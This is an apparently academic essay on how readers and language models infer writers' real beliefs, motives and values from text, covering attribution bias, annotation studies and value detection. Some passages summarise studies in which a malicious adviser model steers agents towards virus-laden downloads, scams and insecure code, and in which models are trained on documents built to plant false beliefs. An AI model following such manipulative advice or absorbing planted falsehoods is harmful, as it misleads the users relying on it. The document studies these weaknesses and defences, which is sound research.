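Jones and Harris concluded that people see an assigned essay as more informative about its writer's opinion than "a rational analysis" would suggest. Psychologists call this *correspondence bias*, or the *fundamental attribution error*. But the experiments had no real writer whose opinion could prove the readers wrong. The conclusion depends on a theory that the order to write the essay fully explains it, so readers should infer nothing from it about the writer.

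Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, reject that theory because people don't always obey. When a researcher in 1980 asked students to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% did so. An essay written to order therefore shows at least that its writer did not object strongly enough to refuse. Let q be the probability that a student writes in Castro's favour. In their model,

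ln(q / (1 − q)) = s + d,

where s is the push from the situation and d is the student's own attitude, each positive if it favours Castro. With both at 0, the student is equally likely to write either essay. An instruction with an s of 2 would make a neutral student comply 88% of the time. The reader knows s, sees the essay and works back to d by Bayes' rule. She should always move some way towards the essay's position, though less far the stronger the instruction.

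This is a good defence of the direction of the readers' inference, but the size of the inference is harder to justify. Suppose 30% of students favour Castro. All of them would defend him if told to, and so would 85% of the others. An assigned defence then raises the probability that its writer favours Castro only from 0.30 to 0.34. If two-thirds of the others would comply, the probability rises to 0.39. The 85% comes from a 1995 version of the Castro experiment by the psychologists Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, who asked readers how often they expected writers to comply. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with these expectations.

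*Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) models attitudes as varying in strength as well as direction. This makes the shifts in readers' judgements larger, because the writer of even an assigned essay is unlikely to be one of the position's fiercest opponents. With the values used in the paper, an assigned essay moves the reader about 60% as far as a chosen one, close to the 50% that Jones and Harris observed. But attitudes vary so widely in the model that about a quarter of students told to defend Castro would attack him instead. That rate might be right for volunteers asked for a favour, but it seems too high for people sitting an exam or competing in a debate. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values rather than fitting them to data, and they accept that people may misjudge particular kinds of pressure.

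Two other results make a general bias towards attributing behaviour to character less likely. In 1982 the psychologist George Quattrone told readers that a writer already held the opinion in his essay, and asked whether the experimenters might have influenced what he wrote. Readers still inferred some pressure. People who always neglected the situation would not do this, but it follows from the model, because neither an attitude nor an instruction guarantees an essay. A 1971 experiment varied the strength of essays about legalizing marijuana. When writers had no choice of side, readers thought that someone who wrote a weak essay against legalization favoured it more than someone who wrote a weak essay for it. The model gives the same result, because the instruction alone should have produced a stronger essay.

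Neither side of this dispute considers that debaters' own opinions shift somewhat towards the side they have to argue. Readers may therefore be right to credit a writer with a little of his assigned opinion, even if he would never have refused the task. But none of this justifies Nalipay's readers, who could be right to ignore the instruction only if it had almost no influence on the writer.

### Tweets checked against surveys

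Readers' judgments can be tested more directly on real writers whose opinions are known. Joseph and colleagues used 1,372 tweets by the 1,129 people whose survey answers they had, and five of the researchers annotated them. Two of the five read each tweet, judged whether its writer was for, against or neutral, and rated their confidence. They were supposed to choose "very confident" only when the tweet stated the position outright.

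Two annotators were more likely to agree when they were confident. The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet, whatever the topic. When only one was very confident, alpha was between 0.7 and 0.9. When neither was, it dropped sharply, to 0.40 for lockdowns, and was below 0 for some combinations.

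| Topic | Tweets with at least one very confident annotator | Survey respondents classed as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 72% | 18% |
| Vaccines | 60% | 44% |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 8% |
| Lockdowns | 39% | 37% |

Views on lockdowns were hard to judge because lockdowns affected so much of daily life. Tweets such as the one about staying at home with children complained about one effect without taking a side on the policy. An opinion for or against Trump is simpler to express, but both annotators were still partly guessing on nearly half of the tweets about him.

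The researchers then compared the labels with the surveys, leaving out tweets for which either annotator was not at all confident. The annotators recognized nearly everyone who opposed Trump, supported masks or vaccines, or took a clear side on lockdowns. They did worse with Trump's supporters and with opponents of masks and vaccines, and placed some of them on the other side.

Labels were more reliable when they assigned someone an opinion that was less welcome on this left-leaning platform. Excluding neutral survey answers, more than 90% of the labels that marked someone as pro-Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns matched the surveys, but 25 to 30% of those that marked someone as anti-Trump or in favour of masks or vaccines did not.

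The annotators did worst with people whom the survey classed as neutral, recognizing almost none of them on any of the four topics. This is partly because the survey counted people as neutral if they were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, although they were leaning one way, or if they had middling views on lockdowns. The annotators also mostly used "neutral" to mean that a tweet gave no sign of a position, not that its writer had no firm position.

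The mistake would still matter to anyone training software on the labels. The software would classify almost everyone as a supporter or an opponent, even though the team deliberately sampled roughly equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people.

### Which mismatches are strategic

Joseph and colleagues attribute the disagreement between tweets and surveys to three causes, and most of what they describe involves no attempt to mislead anyone. The first is that the tweets and survey answers often came from different times. Most survey answers about masks date from May and June 2020, while most tweets about them came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue. Someone who was unsure in May and convinced in August could have honestly expressed a different view each time.

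Tweets and survey answers also capture different things. Everyone surveyed answered the same policy question, including people who had never thought of raising the subject. People tweet when something has happened, such as an election or their own vaccination, and often about only one aspect of it. A parent who shares a joke about home schooling may leave out her support for lockdowns because nobody has asked about it, not because she wants to hide it.

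The third cause is error. Respondents can answer carelessly or give a Twitter handle that isn't theirs, and annotators can misread. The instructions also encouraged annotators to make educated guesses, such as inferring that someone who supports masks also supports vaccines. Such guesses are usually sensible, but the meaning of a clue can change over time. Early in the pandemic, one person in the data shared a pro-mask message from Rick Scott, a Republican senator for Florida. Some months later, Scott was both supporting and criticising masks, so sharing his posts would have suggested something different.

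Joseph and colleagues suspect that Twitter's norms discourage people from posting the indecision they admit to in a survey. If so, undecided people mostly distort the record by not posting until they have made up their minds, and few of them need to write anything false. Some people may also have tweeted a more liberal opinion than they held. The data don't distinguish these people from those whom annotators misread, so the 25 to 30% of contradicted labels is not an estimate of how many people were insincere.

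Concealment is easier to suspect when a writer has an obvious motive. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations and outside annotators both labelled the emotions in the participants' messages. Some messages that participants marked as annoyed looked neutral to the annotators. A customer who wants help has good reason to stay civil, but annoyance can also fail to show in a message because it is short.

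### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators, partly because models are cheaper. Li and colleagues compared both with writers' own labels for their posts. The models scored higher, but only because they found more of the emotions. They identified 50% of the emotions writers had marked, while readers of the writer's own age group, sex and race identified 29%. When the models named an emotion, they were right 38% of the time, the same rate as those readers.

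Both models and people were poor at recognizing posts that their writers had called neutral, much as Joseph's annotators were poor at recognizing neutral people. The models also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. Researchers usually check the quality of labels by measuring agreement, which here would have made the models look more accurate than they were.

Models do better when they can read many texts by one person. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who identified as Republicans or Democrats. GPT-4o inferred a user's party from a single argument with an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score rose to about 0.75 when the researchers combined its judgements of each user's political arguments, and to 0.74 for arguments about religion.

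Like the human annotators, GPT-4o was more accurate when it was more confident. Its predictions were close to guesses on the texts where its confidence was lowest and scored above 0.8 where it was highest. Using only each user's highest-confidence texts gave some of the best results, even though on non-political subjects this meant keeping about 30% of what people had written. A reader trying to infer someone's politics may therefore do better to look for a few revealing passages than to average over everything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may be more accurate.

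Lee and colleagues got higher scores on Reddit, 0.83 for political subjects and 0.80 for the rest, but their way of labelling users inflates these scores. The users had not stated a party, and the researchers assigned one to those whose comments had won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum, which selects for typical members. Five human annotators read samples of the users' comments and matched the assigned party 85% of the time on average, and 92% by majority vote. Survey answers are a better check, and *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) uses them to assess models that look up a person's profile on X and estimate their political orientation, age, gender and social class.

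Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more confident when inferring a writer's party from texts with politically charged words, including "abortion", "taxes", "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Such clues could help with a strategic writer, who chooses her words carefully when she discusses a tax bill but may not notice what her remarks about cars suggest. They are weaker evidence of what she thinks about the bill, because a model that relies on them attributes to her the usual opinion of people who write like her. If she is a Republican who wants higher taxes, the model could infer her party correctly but still get her opinion wrong.

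## How well language models read motives

A reader has to notice a writer's motive before discounting for it. Suppose a user tells a language model that a stranger recommended a credit card and will earn $100 if she gets it. The model only has to decide how much to discount the advice. If it finds the same recommendation in a blog post that doesn't mention the $100, it first has to infer that somebody may have paid for the post. Models from 2024 discounted advice well when the prompt stated the incentive, but did much worse with ordinary text. Newer models still show a similar gap in several kinds of test.

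### When the prompt gives the motive

Wu and colleagues began with a guessing game in which two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and guess the difference between the number of each color. Player 1 has easy pictures, and Player 2 has hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 sees a number from Player 1 and can revise the guess. The number is either advice that Player 1 chose to send, which could be meant to mislead, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 has secretly seen.

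GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the secretly seen answers than towards the advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one. Reasoning in writing before answering made them easier to sway, and they then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, whereas people moved about a third of the way.

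The second experiment repeated Oktar and colleagues' test of advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine, with its 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. Wu and colleagues asked each model how good the recommended option was, and separately how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each incentive was. They compared the models' ratings of the options with people's. They also put each model's trust and incentive ratings into the vigilance equations to see whether its ratings of the options followed from them.

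| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the vigilance equations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.925 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| o1 | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.643 | 0.326 |

The last three, which are reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering, did worse than the first four. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the equations was 0.79 when the adviser spoke to the model directly and −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received the advice. In the second role, its answers barely depended on who was speaking or what they stood to gain. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old.

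The high scores are also easier to achieve than they look. A rule that trusts friends more and paid advisers less would do well on these 16 combinations, as it did for people in Oktar and colleagues' first experiment. Their second experiment would be a harder test, because the adviser's gain was also the reader's, so a larger bonus should raise trust.

### When the text only hints at it

The models did much worse on real advertisements. In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names from the transcripts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The product ratings should again have followed from the other two, but they correlated with the equations' predictions at between −0.01 and 0.19, depending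 on the model and the prompt.

Adding a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight. The largest rise, for GPT-4o, was from −0.01 to 0.31. The equations also generally fitted better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. Both results suggest that the models could use information about motives but failed to pick it out from everything else in a transcript.

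Some of the drop from the second experiment may come from the materials. In that experiment, the advisers ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and the bonuses from nothing to $1,000, and each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, which made the contrasts obvious. The YouTube channels all had sponsors, and the models rated each video separately. When trust and incentives vary less, they correlate less with anything else. A transcript also contains information about the product, which a sensible reader would use but the equations leave out. Wu and colleagues compared the ratings with the equations rather than with the products' real quality, so the result shows that the models barely used their own opinions of the channels, but not that they misjudged the products.

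A reader who doesn't know the writer's incentive can still look for signs of lying in the wording. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results for 3,653 programs that classify statements as truthful or deceptive. On average, the programs were right 74.4% of the time when half the statements were deceptive. After adjustment for other differences between studies, large language models scored 79% and older statistical methods 80%, but only 12 reports had tested large language models, and some of those models were very old.

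Even this accuracy would be of little use on a corpus in which most statements are sincere. If one statement in ten were deceptive and a program classified both kinds with 74.4% accuracy, about three-quarters of the statements it flagged as deceptive would be sincere. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Most of the research concerns outright fabrication, such as fake reviews, so it offers little evidence about a landowner who writes to the newspaper and mentions only the two towns where a bypass worked.

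### Bad advice in the middle of a task

A model's ratings may not predict how it uses advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2026 three kinds of task: finding a safe download when some websites had viruses, picking the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, and choosing which of four changes to a program would fix a security flaw. GPT-5 sent the model a suggestion with each decision. The researchers had told GPT-5 either to help or to steer the model away from the best choice. They told the models that the suggestions came from an external adviser but did not mention the adviser's motive.

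Without advice, the six models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. Models that did better on their own were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. With malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the programming tasks. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of them on websites, but all six models did much worse on average when the advice was malicious.

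The models could still tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge a plan but trust advisers naively. That seems right, but the question was about the action, not the adviser, so a model could rate a suggestion poorly without suspecting malice.

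Telling the models that a suggestion might be helpful or manipulative raised their success under malicious advice by 18 points. A more elaborate method raised it by 36 points. In this method, one part of the system rates the suggested action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's message, and the adviser's benevolence, λ, is estimated from that rating, v. The method treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability that a benevolent adviser would make such a suggestion, and (1 − v)/2 as the probability that a malicious one would. It then moves λ part of the way towards the value given by Bayes' rule.

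Both remedies lost most of the benefit of helpful advice, about 16 and 17 points, and the formula shows why. If λ starts at 0.5, one suggestion with a positive rating v raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v². The system follows the adviser over its own choice only if λ exceeds the system's usual success rate of about 0.7. A typical helpful suggestion has a rating of 0.54, which raises λ to just 0.57. The rating would have to reach about 0.9 to change the decision. In tasks with a single decision, much of the protection therefore comes from ignoring the adviser. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, report gains from prompting models to think about a teacher's purpose, but they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so their study doesn't show whether newer models need less help.

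Models can also notice that something is wrong with a source and follow it anyway. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source supported its figure with an impossibly small margin of error, 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim on its own, each of the six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, impossible statistics still increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did.

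The Claude models' written reasoning included doubts about the impossible margin in only 15 to 29% of cases, and in those cases the models still endorsed the source about half the time or more. Pradhan and Goley say that prompts to check the statistics made models sceptical of everything. This overstates the effect on Claude Opus 4.5 a little. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following this one, a prompt to check for consistency lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05. The experiment is about bad evidence rather than bad motives, but a strategic writer could exploit the same weakness by making a claim look rigorous.

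### The motives models attribute to people

Some of the trust may come from a general tendency to think well of people. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and motives, and five models answered the same questions.

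The models largely agreed with people about which of the doctor's choices showed good character, but not about why he made them, a difference that a researcher who checked only the moral verdicts would have missed. On a six-point scale, the models rated his wish to help others an average of 1.13 points higher than people did, and his wish to harm or embarrass his colleague 1.07 points lower. People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than one who kept quiet, but all five models thought he was keener.

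The gap remains in newer models. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, these models rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did and his wish to do harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. The two studies asked their questions in slightly different ways, so their results don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

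To test whether such models suspect malice without reporting it, Wu and Shi examined a smaller open model, Gemma 4 12B, with *probes*, simple programs that estimate a property from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on short texts that stated a person's motive outright. They compared the probes' readings with the model's answers on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. When the doctor told the hospital, the reading for a wish to harm was 0.10 and the answer was −0.02, a difference that was not significant. For concern for others, the reading was 0.05 and the answer was 0.79. The answers apparently didn't leave out any suspicion, but they attributed more concern for others to the doctor than the probe detected in the model's internal activity. A probe detects only the kind of signal it was trained to find, so the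 model could represent suspicion in some other way.

The difference between using a stated motive and suggesting one unprompted was clearest when Gemma answered in its own words. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on what he did, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. After the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, 55 to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish.

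The characters are fictional, so nobody can say whether the models or the people judged them more accurately. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers. But a reader who suspects malice only when given a reason for it will do badly with writers who hide their reasons, if the habit carries over from fictional characters to real writers.

### Whether models read as they expect others to write

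A language model might reach the same conclusions as the pragmatic reader in an RSA model by using a shortcut, such as a remembered rule, that could fail in unfamiliar cases. This may explain a result from Zheng and colleagues' study of Moore's paradox, which covered 12 situations that Robin might be in. The models' predictions of what she would say often did not match their explanations of her odd sentence.

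In one case, a woman on a skywalk has good evidence that it is safe but believes it is not. Most of the models expected her to say that the skywalk is not safe and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when they started from that sentence, they accepted that she might be in this situation.

Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned first. When a model had said Robin would not use the sentence in a situation, it later accepted that situation as an explanation for the sentence 2 to 34% of the time without reasoning and 27 to 58% of the time with it, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they recognized a famous puzzle and applied what they knew about it. The study had to convert ratings into a yes or no for each situation, so some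 mismatches may come from ratings close to the cutoff. Four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting had no mismatches, three of them without reasoning.

This matters for inferring beliefs because most insincere text doesn't resemble a well-known puzzle. A model can correctly predict that a frightened employee would praise her boss's cake whatever she thought of it, but that helps only if the model also uses this knowledge when interpreting her praise.

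### What predicting text teaches about its author

Language models learn how different people write largely by predicting text. As Andreas argues, a model predicts the next words better if it can infer who probably wrote the previous ones. In the case of the book reviewer who may be frank or kind, a model with no information about him should give his next review a 0.675 probability of using the word "great". After five reviews that all use it, he is probably kind, and the probability for the sixth rises to 0.86. A model that keeps track of his earlier praise will therefore make fewer errors, even though nobody has labelled him as kind.

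Models learn a good deal about individual writers. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that a model's rating, from 0 to 3, of its familiarity with a person's name or username strongly predicted how accurately it recognized that person's writing. The same knowledge let models write imitations that a model attributed to the person. But recognizing or imitating a writer requires knowledge of how she writes, which is different from knowledge of what she thinks.

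Training a model to predict text rewards it for representing a writer's belief only if the belief affects the words. A frank reviewer who likes nearly every book and a kind one who likes only half may both call nearly every book "great". A model that sees only how often each uses the word can predict both perfectly without distinguishing them. If the frank reviewer sometimes explains what he liked, or the kind one complains to a friend online, telling them apart improves the model's predictions. How much a model learns about private beliefs therefore depends on how often writers reveal them in the training text.

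A similar argument explains how a model could learn to tell true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts, then developed an internal signal that separated true from false because this helped it predict what came next. Such a signal would work for a careless website that gets most things wrong. It is less likely to work for a skilled liar, who surrounds one false claim with true ones, or for the landowner, whose letter contains no false statements.

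Training can also teach a model which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias referred to. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with other facts in the training text, and those with the second always contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two tags. These were all correct, and the training text had no other facts to check them against. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the aliases introduced with the first tag.

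The effect was small and appeared only when the alias came before the person's name. The main model had just 2.8 billion parameters, and larger models in the same family showed a stronger effect, so today's models may well learn this kind of trust more easily. But the experiment made learning easy by labelling every statement with its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures models' media literacy, points out that models often see only one document at a time in training. To notice that a document contradicts an earlier one, they have to rely on memories that are not clearly tied to a source.

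Models' trust in sources is not very stable. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information and found that they favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among sources also varied with context. Varying with context is sensible, since a medical journal deserves more trust about drugs than about football, but a claim doesn't become more likely to be true when the same source repeats it.

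### Whether a model separates belief from words

None of these results shows that a model trained on a corpus distinguishes what a writer believed from what she wrote. A direct test would need texts by writers who often misstated their opinions in writing, but whose real opinions the researchers knew. The researchers would train a model on the texts without revealing those opinions, then ask it what each writer thought. Tests from 2025 and 2026 approximate this test in different ways.

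*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on documents that began by warning that somebody had made them up to give language models a false belief. The models still came to believe the claims more than before, although the warnings weakened the effect. When the researchers instead showed models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognized the documents as false. A further variation suggested that models would not absorb the claims if they treated the training as role-play. The effect of training despite the warnings is discouraging for irony and advocacy in a corpus, which seldom come with any warning. However, the experiments measured what the models themselves came to believe, and a model could absorb a false claim and still recognize that its writer was pretending.

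A model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it has learned about a writer. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and finds that it changes how a model reports what it represents internally. Gemma's answers about the whistleblowing doctor also differed from its internal readings. A test based only on answers could therefore miss a distinction the model had learned.

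*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether models including Llama 3.3 70B represent what people once believed separately from what is true. It compared claims that people in some historical period believed with claims they thought false. A probe that separated the two was almost unrelated to a probe that separated true statements from false ones. This suggests that the representations are separate, though the paper warns that truth probes may be tracking how plausible a statement sounds.

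That does separate beliefs from facts, but the beliefs belong to a whole period. A model learns them from what people wrote at the time and what later writers said about them. If a seventeenth-century minister privately doubted that witches existed but preached against them to keep his post, his sermons would still count as evidence that people of his time believed in witches. The probe cannot show whether the model detects his doubt.

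## From recovered opinions to values

Suppose a reader correctly infers that four residents of a town oppose a new factory on a nearby meadow. One wants to protect the meadow's wildlife. Another expects the company to close its plant in the next town and put people there out of work. A third thinks it unfair that her district gets every polluting business, and the fourth owns a house that would lose value.

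The four residents agree only until the plan changes. If the company compensated homeowners, only the fourth resident would drop his objection. A promise to keep the old plant open would satisfy only the second, and moving the factory to the derelict site next to the meadow would satisfy only the first. A machine that had recorded only that all four sincerely opposed the plan could not predict these reactions, so it would be little use to them once the company made an offer.

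Templeton, Fleischmann and Boyd-Graber (2011), in *Simulating Audiences*, show that one opinion can go with many values. A hundred people completed a values questionnaire and rated how far they agreed with 53 paragraphs about Park51, a planned Islamic community centre in downtown Manhattan. People who scored high on security, tradition, conformity, power, achievement or self-direction agreed more with paragraphs against the centre than people who scored low. Only universalism, concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, clearly showed the opposite pattern. Knowing that someone opposed the centre would therefore leave at least six candidate values, and a correlation doesn't show that any of them was the person's reason.

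The writer's stated reasons may not reveal his values either, because people who design public persuasion campaigns pay close attention to the audience's values, as Templeton and colleagues note. If the homeowner writes to the local paper about the wildlife, his letter could be identical to the first resident's. It helps to distinguish the *values invoked* in a text, which the writer appeals to, from the *values held*, which the writer actually has.

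### Finding values in text

Most research on detecting values uses a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which originally had ten values. He defines values as goals that guide a person's life across many situations and vary in importance.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
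| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one), universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature) |

In Schwartz's theory, benevolence is a general concern for friends and family, which differs from the weight an adviser gives to one reader's interests. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and competing values on opposite sides. A later version divides the circle into 19 values.

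In 2022 Kiesel and colleagues released a dataset of the values behind arguments from four cultures. In ValueEval, a 2023 shared task, teams built programs to identify such values. *EAVIT* (2025) reports that language models do this better than earlier methods. If the argument is that the factory would poison the river, the program should name a value that makes this a good reason, such as universalism. It would be a good reason no matter who gave it, so the right answer is the same for the first resident and the homeowner.

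Annotators often label a text with a value even when its writer rejects that value. Under the rules in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), annotators label "I never went to church" as expressing tradition and separately record a negative stance towards it. This is sensible for finding what a text is about, but a system that kept the value label and dropped the stance would treat an atheist's complaints as evidence that the atheist values tradition.

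A fixed list can also miss what matters in a particular dispute. Friedman and colleagues instead start from the texts, using software to extract observations, evaluations and "agendas" (claims about what people should do). They applied it to interviews with mothers in India about why a woman might feed her newborn colostrum (the first breast milk) or cow's milk. Texts on both sides described mother's milk as healthy and cow's milk as clean, but they differed on whether colostrum was dirty or made babies ill. The two sides may well have wanted the same thing for their babies, so inferring their values from the choice of milk could suggest a conflict of values that didn't exist.

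*Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate* (Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues, 2015) examined testimony about whether internet providers should have to treat all traffic alike. Annotators marked the values in the testimony, and software then learned which words went with each value. Like all these methods, this one measures the use of words that invoke values. A witness who talks about freedom may care about it, or may expect her audience to care about it, and the method counts her words the same way in both cases.

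People often disagree even about which values a writer has invoked. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated posts from X for all 19 values. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they were split on humility. On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of only 0.20. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.17, rising to 0.29 after training on the posts that raters agreed about most. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because most ratings were zero, so a small difference can change the whole ranking of values.

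Some raters may also have been projecting their own values onto the posts. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.33 by adjusting the model to each rater, which helps predict what a given reader will see. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model's labels came closer to the raters' consensus than a typical rater's did. But neither study compared the labels with the values of the people who wrote the posts.

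### Comparing texts with their writers' own answers

In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire. They sorted the words of the essays into 16 themes, such as religion, honesty and work, and compared each theme with each of the questionnaire's ten values. Most of the 160 pairs had correlations below 0.1. People who wrote more about religion did tend to value tradition, and those who wrote about honesty were slightly more likely to value benevolence. The links were weaker still among 1,260 Facebook users who had not been asked to write about their values.

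One participant wrote of trying to "work hard and make money in an honest fashion" and used words about work at more than four times the average rate, but rated achievement on the questionnaire as no more important than the average value. Boyd and colleagues blame the questionnaire for such mismatches. They point out that themes in the first essay were related to 14 of 27 themes in a second essay, about what people had done in the past week, while the questionnaire scores were related to only 6. But this comparison favours the essays, because it compares word counts with other word counts from the same person. The word "child", for example, belonged to a theme in both essays, and parents are likely to mention their children whatever the question.

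In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues used a list of 1,068 words that experts had assigned to Schwartz's ten values. They tested it on the same essays and on a similar set of Facebook users, so their results are not independent of the earlier ones. In the essays, writers' use of a value's words correlated with their own rating of that value for seven of the ten values, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.31. On Facebook, this was true for six values, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.16.

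Words about power, security and conformity did not significantly track the corresponding values in either set. In the essays, people who used many words about benevolence were more likely to value conformity than benevolence. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people avoid expressing a wish for power because others disapprove of it, and express kindness because others encourage it. This is speculation, but concern for social image would produce this pattern. If it is right, a system that learned values by counting words would overestimate how kind people are and miss much of their wish for power.

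They also compared each person's whole profile of ten values in the text with the profile from the questionnaire. Part of any match is uninformative, because most people rank the values in roughly the same order. The last column of the table shows the match without the part that comes from resembling the average person. The figures for acquaintances come from a separate study they cite.

| Source of the estimate | Match with the writer's questionnaire | Match beyond the average profile |
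|---|---|---|
| Word counts, essays about values | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Word counts, Facebook posts | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Someone who knows the person well | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Some earlier studies did better by combining many categories of words. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, in two of these studies the combined categories explained 13 to 21% of the variance in Reddit and Facebook users' questionnaire scores, equivalent to correlations of about 0.36 to 0.46.

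Whole organizations can also invoke values they don't hold. In American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, Republicans used more words associated with openness to change than Democrats did, although surveys find that Republican supporters value openness less. Ponizovskiy and colleagues think this is because a party can use words such as "freedom" and "liberty" to argue for leaving things as they are, for instance on gun ownership. If they are right, counting words would lead a reader to infer the opposite of the party's actual values.

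Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a friendly chatbot for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average. A language model then read each person's chats and answered Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire on that person's behalf. Its estimates of the 19 values correlated with people's own at about 0.58. They matched exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time.

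This looks much better than the dictionary, but some of the agreement would occur by chance. Two people who answered at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within a point of each other 44% of the time, and more often if both favoured the upper half of the scale. Much of the 0.58 may also come from the ranking of values that most people share. A stricter test is whether the model could tell which participants held a given value more strongly. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its best result for any value was 0.48, for humility. That is a rough estimate, because there were only 20 participants, all in their twenties.

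The model also treated silence as indifference. One man rated living in a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's explanation, that this was "not really something I think about", he began to agree with it. This is worrying if such inferences are to be checked by asking the people concerned, because a fluent explanation can change their answer.

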